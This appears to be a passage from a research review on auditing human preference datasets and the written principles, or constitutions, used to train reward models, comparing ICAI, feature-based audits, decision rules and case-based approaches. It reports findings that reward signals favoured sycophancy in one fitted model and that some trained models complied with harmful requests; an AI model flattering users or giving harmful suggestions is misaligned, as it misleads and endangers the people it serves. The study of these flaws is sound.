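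Chatbot Arena voters tend to reward length, so the difference in length fits their preferences. But in the 2024 arena data, enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 and compliments 0.02, and the comparison doesn't explain why Meta's arena version was so effusive. The choice of annotator is unlikely to explain such large gaps between the two versions. When Findeis and colleagues replaced Gemini with a Claude model as the annotator in a comparison of other models, the differences between model families typically changed by about 0.1 on a trait, and by 0.54 at most.

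### Finding features without asking for reasons

ICAI starts from a language model's guesses about why a response won, and Feedback Forensics mostly starts from the researchers' own list. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, start from the differences between the responses themselves. Their method has four steps:

1. The researchers subtract the embedding of one response from that of the other, as Henneking and Beger did.
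2. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature tends to capture a difference that recurs across many pairs.
3. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what the responses differ in. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't match its values.
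4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The first three steps don't use the annotators' choices, so developers can run them before paying anyone to label the data. These steps show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair take an equally secular view, for example, the choices can't reveal a preference between secular and traditional values.

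Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. On a measure of prediction where guessing scores 0.5, the features averaged 0.672 and a fine-tuned reward model 0.766. They calculated that the features recovered, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for about four active features per pair, but it leaves a good part of what the reward model learned unexplained.

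They also found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as ICAI did, including some worrying ones that ICAI missed. The largest effect on Chatbot Arena was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these responses had rightly refused a toxic request while the rival response complied. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data showed the opposite preference, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Developers commonly mix the two datasets, which would mean training on contradictory signals.

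Feedback Forensics includes refusals in its list of traits, and its result points in the same direction. A language model can therefore detect this preference when asked about it, so ICAI's difficulty was in proposing the right principle.

### Correlations and reasons

All three methods find correlations. As Findeis and colleagues stress, a principle that fits the choices may have played no part in the annotators' thinking. Movva and colleagues give an example from Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, where responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability mostly had nothing to do with the question, so the annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant answers. An auditor who saw only the correlation might have concluded that the annotators didn't care about the environment,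 although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

Some of these annotators had also written down their reasons for choosing, which allowed a rare direct check of the features. A language model judged that 60.4% of their explanations matched at least one active feature in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features therefore have some connection with the reasons people give. But matches by chance are common, and people are not always good at explaining their own choices.

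A correlation in preference data can affect a reward model even if it has nothing to do with the annotators' reasons, because the model is trained only on their choices. Responses about sustainability tend to lose in Community Alignment, so a reward model trained on it may score them lower even when a user asks about sustainability. An audit can warn of this risk without establishing why the annotators chose as they did. Finding out whether a particular model has learned the pattern requires testing that model.

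### What an audit can miss

Preference data may contain harmful biases even when an audit finds no harmful principle. Findeis and colleagues saw no direct evidence of bias about gender or minorities in their constitutions, but they attribute this to small datasets and a focus on broad principles. Such biases tend to affect few pairs, and the preferences in those pairs often have another plausible explanation.

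The method could easily miss a preference for offensive responses. If the preference applied to 0.7% of pairs, as in the Chatbot Arena sample above, the 500 arena pairs that supplied candidates for the bias study would have contained three or four examples. A language model would have had to identify the pattern from one of those pairs, and the resulting principle would have had to survive clustering. Even then, the standard algorithm would have removed it, because it drops principles with less than 10% coverage.

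Averages can also hide disagreement between annotators. In the Community Alignment dataset, people strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators had the opposite preference. A principle in favour of lists would misdescribe what those annotators prefer, even though it fits the dataset as a whole.

### Correcting the data

Findeis and colleagues suggest, but did not test, several remedies for a bias found in an audit. Developers could filter out the pairs that support it, add or favour pairs that count against it, or edit the constitution and relabel the data with it.

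Movva and colleagues tested a related remedy. They swapped the winning and losing responses in the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. On the safety section of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% after 1,000 swaps. Performance on other subjects, such as mathematics, did not change detectably. This is good evidence that an audit can locate the choices that make a reward model unsafe. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected model, so the effect on a chatbot's responses is unknown.

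The correction also affects how Chatbot Arena ranks models. With the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's rating scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, overtaking Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Swapping labels works when it is clear which response should have won, for example when one refuses a toxic request and the other complies. A bias towards length is harder to correct this way because the longer response is sometimes better. Reversing every choice that favoured the longer response would teach the model to prefer short answers regardless of quality.

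Another option is to let people correct a model's interpretation of their choices as they make them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and on films with 449. A language model suggested reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condensed those reasons into ten named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. Each participant then made 20 choices, and a preference model used them to learn how much that person valued each dimension.

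A model restricted to the named dimensions predicted unseen choices better than one restricted to ten random directions in the same embedding space, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Some participants also saw three of the model's inferences after each choice and could correct them. Those who adjusted each inference on a five-level scale improved the model's accuracy by a further 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. Those who could only keep or delete an inference improved it by 4.5 points on dilemmas but made no significant difference on films (−0.7 points).

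In all four cases, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections, even where the corrections had not improved the predictions. People's approval of an explanation is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate. The corrections helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and the advantage faded as the number of choices grew.

In these experiments, people corrected a model of their own tastes, which is easier than repairing a large dataset whose annotators can no longer be consulted. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied their method to AI responses but did not test this application on participants. There, fifteen named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 15% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

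## Whether a list of principles settles a choice

An audit can examine principles one at a time, but a constitution has to settle which of two responses is better, and several of its principles may apply and favor different responses. Clifford and colleagues, including Findeis, argue that a constitution is therefore not yet a decision rule, because it lists some considerations but doesn't specify how to combine them.

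Suppose response A is more detailed and better formatted than response B, but B is more factually correct. A constitution with one principle favoring each of these qualities gives two votes for A and one for B. A majority vote picks A, but a rule that follows the most accurate principle may pick B, and the list of principles doesn't specify which rule to use.

It would help to know how accurate each principle is. If the principles made their mistakes independently, the best rule would add up the votes and give a principle with accuracy $a$ the weight

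$$w = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the principle about facts is right 75% of the time, its weight is 1.10. If the other two are each right 60% of the time, their weights add up to 0.81 and B wins. At 65% each, they add up to 1.24 and A wins. But detailed responses often have more formatting, so counting both votes in full may count some of the same evidence twice. The written list doesn't include the accuracies or the overlaps.

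### One list, five ways to apply it

Clifford and colleagues use the term executor for whatever turns a constitution into a choice. In ICAI this is usually the constitutional annotator. They compared such a language-model judge with four fixed rules that see only the principles' votes:

- a majority vote
- a priority vote, which follows the most accurate principle that applies
- a decision tree, which asks about a few votes in sequence
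- LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small trees

The researchers ran the comparison on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models, making 18 combinations. An algorithm built each constitution of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the principle that most improved the majority vote on the training pairs. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy on new pairs, with margins of error of two to three points. ICAI+ is the researchers' refined version of the method.

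| Executor | ICAI principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the ICAI principles, the judge and the majority vote picked the same response in 73.4% of pairs, well above the roughly 53% expected from their accuracies if their mistakes were unrelated. They still disagreed on more than a quarter of pairs, where the choice depended on which of them applied the principles.

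The decision tree did worst, and a theorem by Clifford and colleagues may explain why. Suppose an odd number $d$ of principles each vote for A or B. A branch of the tree can output A as the majority winner only after checking $(d+1)/2$ votes for A. That leaves at most $(d-1)/2$ votes unchecked, so the branch covers at most $2^{(d-1)/2}$ of the $2^{d-1}$ voting patterns in which A wins. The tree therefore needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ branches, or 16,384 for 29 principles, so a tree small enough to read has to base its output on only a few principles.

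### Where the judge's advantage comes from

A language-model judge, unlike a fixed rule, can ignore a silly principle, guess what a vague one means, and fill gaps in the list with its own preferences. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the judge rather than the constitution.

In one of the 18 combinations, for example, DeepSeek v3.1 wrote principles for AlpacaEval. At least half of the 30 applied to none of the 128 test pairs, and the average principle applied to 7% of the pairs. The majority vote scored 61.7% and the judge 68.0%. The majority rule picks response A whenever the votes tie, so with this few votes it must often have picked A by default. The judge could still choose the response it would have chosen without the principles.

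Overfitting explains part of the gap, though. The algorithm had picked principles that suited the majority vote on the training pairs. The vote's score fell almost nine points from 69.5% on those pairs when it was tested on new ones, while the judge's fell by two. When the researchers picked principles by ICAI's own ranking instead, the judge's lead shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4. The published comparisons include no default annotator, so it is unclear how much the list itself contributed. In the 2024 AlpacaEval test, GPT-4o did slightly better without a constitution.

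ICAI+ is designed to make the choice depend more on the list. It tests each candidate on up to 100 training pairs and drops it early if it rarely applies or, in most runs, if it is right on fewer than 55% of the pairs it covers. The language model then rewrites candidates that are 55% to 65% accurate, and ICAI+ tests the new wording in the same way. On AlpacaEval, the original method produced rules such as preferring "more specific hashtags", while ICAI+ produced a rule to prefer concrete details except when the prompt asks for brevity.

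Across the 18 combinations, the average coverage of the selected principles rose from about 17% of test pairs to 50%. The majority vote gained four points of accuracy and almost caught up with the judge, which gained only one. The judge may have gained less because much of its accuracy never came from the list, or both may have been nearing the limit of what anyone can predict from such noisy choices. Agreement between them rose to 78.4%, so they still chose differently in more than a fifth of pairs despite their similar accuracy. For an audit, the majority vote now looks like the better option because a reader can see exactly which principles decided each case, and it is only about a point less accurate.

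### Giving each principle a weight

Developers can also set the weights openly. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 behaviours and used 89 of them. A language model scores a response on each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To get starting weights, the researchers asked models to rank responses using the constitution as a guide, then fitted the weights to those rankings.

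For one model, Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution explicitly discourages. Nobody could have found this by reading the constitution, but in the weighted sum it was a single number with the wrong sign, which the researchers could change. After they penalised sycophancy and retrained the models, ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

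Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made responses both more helpful and more harmful. A constitution that includes principles of helpfulness and avoiding harm doesn't specify how to balance them. The experiments show the effects of different weights but, as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, not which weights are right.

### The same words in another model

If a constitution explains a set of choices, another model should be able to read it and reach similar results. Findeis and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the best constitution that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. GPT-4o scored 70.0% with it. Claude 3 Opus scored 58.9%, up from 24.2% without it, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 59.7%, up from 36.9%. They called this promising, but because the labels were reversed, flipping Opus's default answers would have given about 76%. The test doesn't show that the three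 models understood the principles in the same way.

Clifford and colleagues took ten ICAI principles from each of their six models and had every model vote on all 60. When two models both treated a principle as relevant to a pair, they picked the same response 72.2% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time. So most of the disagreement would exist even with one model, and changing models adds about eight points. The voting prompt probably contributes to the inconsistency, because it includes an instruction to choose a side even when uncertain.

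The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, also lowers the average. Without it, agreement between models averages about 75%, and DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% of votes, almost as often as one model agrees with itself. The problem may therefore shrink as models improve. Refining the principles made little difference, as agreement was 73.0% for ICAI+.

Different models also write different constitutions from the same data. On PRISM, DeepSeek's list included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o-mini's included giving practical advice on cash flow and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. When each model judged by its own list, DeepSeek scored 65.7% and GPT-4o-mini scored 66.0%. Clifford and colleagues chose this example, with its close scores, to show that one set of choices can support very different lists.

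But the two lists were less evenly matched than these scores suggest. Under a majority vote, DeepSeek's list predicted the choices better, scoring 65.2% to GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. GPT-4o-mini's own judgement seems to have made up the difference. Testing constitutions with a fixed executor can therefore reveal differences that don't show up with a language-model judge.

### Asking people for their reasons

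Choices may be the wrong place to look for principles. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators explained their choices. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both replies politely ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model inferring a rule from this choice might suggest a preference for detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter reply sounded "a little snarky" and that its request to rephrase in English seemed dismissive.

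The method proposed there, Grounded Constitutional AI, draws half of its principles from such written reasons and half from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave in general. The argument for including the general statements is that a choice between two responses rarely reveals a principle that both follow. Principles recovered from choices alone are therefore likely to omit rules about serious harm.

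In a survey, 51 people compared a ten-principle constitution of this kind with one that ICAI had produced from the same HelpSteer2 choices. Forty-one preferred the new constitution for their own use, and 10 preferred ICAI's. More people also preferred the new one for governing AI in the United States (40 to 10) and on moral grounding (43 to 2); the rest were ties. But the 50 people who rated the principles one at a time gave ICAI's slightly higher average scores on every measure, most clearly on fairness (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5).

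The content of the constitutions suggests why. ICAI's list is almost entirely about style, such as being clear, being polite and giving detail. Few people would object to any of these principles, and a reader would have to look at the whole list to notice that it contains nothing about harm or bias. All 70 of the comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution.

The survey doesn't show that reasons are a better source than choices, because the general statements may have supplied most of the ethical content. It also measured approval, not how well either list reconstructs the annotators' choices. But the gap in ICAI's list had practical effects, since a constitution can describe everyday choices well and still be a poor guide to dangerous requests. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke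 harmful responses. By their own coding, the model trained on ICAI's list made harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of its responses, compared with 11% for the other model.

People's stated values are also limited evidence of what they prefer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the PRISM participants, who had said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and safety, before rating 29,347 responses. Length, which the survey had not asked about, had the strongest association with the ratings. Among responses to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

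Participants who gave a quality higher priority did not, on average, give more weight to features of the text meant to indicate it, but they did favour models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Stated priorities were therefore of little use for predicting which features of a response people would reward. Concrete requests were more useful, as people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings.

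Longer responses also struck participants as more factual and informative, so someone may sincerely value information and still reward length. A method based only on choices might produce the principle "select the longer response", while one based on reasons might produce "select the more informative response". Both would fit the data, but a model trained on the length rule could satisfy it by padding. The length rule is safer for predicting ratings, but the stated reason is usually better for telling a model what to do.

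### Keeping the cases

Some researchers would rather keep the cases than summarise them. *Case Repositories* describes the owner of a mobile game company who asks an AI for a legal strategy. In workshops with 20 legal experts, participants said that the right kind of response depended on where the company operates, whether its advertisers also collect data, and whether any users are children. A rule about legal advice could not include all of this and stay short, but a judged case keeps such details, including ones whose importance nobody has yet noticed. *Case Repositories* proposes having a language model vary one detail at a time and asking members of the public which responses are appropriate in each version.

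Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a working version of this idea. Their system finds past cases with text similar to the new case. A person or a language model then marks which of them are real precedents and decides the new case the same way. Chen and Zhang compared this method with the use of written guidelines, both for comment moderation in three Reddit communities and for toxicity ratings by two demographic groups. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's judgements significantly better, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people made them and by 20.8 to 32.9 when language models did.

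These effects are large, but the precedents had an advantage because they were the group's own past decisions, whereas the guidelines were general documents that did not draw on those decisions. A fairer comparison would use a method like ICAI to extract principles from the same decisions and test these principles against the precedents.

The gains also depended on making the precedents binding. When people reviewed the precedents and then decided freely, no group improved significantly. Precedents, like principles, have to be applied by some method, and here a fixed rule did better than personal judgement.

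Cases don't always settle what to do next either. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that several rules may fit the precedents equally well, and a judge then has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy. Someone must also decide which differences between two cases matter. Chen and Zhang see an advantage in recording which precedents led to a decision, because others can check those precedents. But to save labour, their system doesn't require an explanation of why a case counts as a precedent, and people would often want to dispute that explanation.

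Written principles make it easier to dispute a preference. Someone who objects to a principle favouring redundant information can delete it from the constitution, but removing the same preference from a library of cases means finding every case that contains it. Findeis and colleagues present being able to inspect and edit principles as a main advantage of their method over reward models. How useful this is depends on how the principles are applied. With a majority vote or a weighted sum, anyone can calculate which choices an edit will change. A language-model judge that already tends to choose answers with redundant information may keep doing so after the principle is deleted.

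The two approaches can also work together. ICAI's testing step already records every pair where applying a principle gives the opposite choice from the annotator's, and a developer could publish some of those pairs beside the principle as examples of where it fails.
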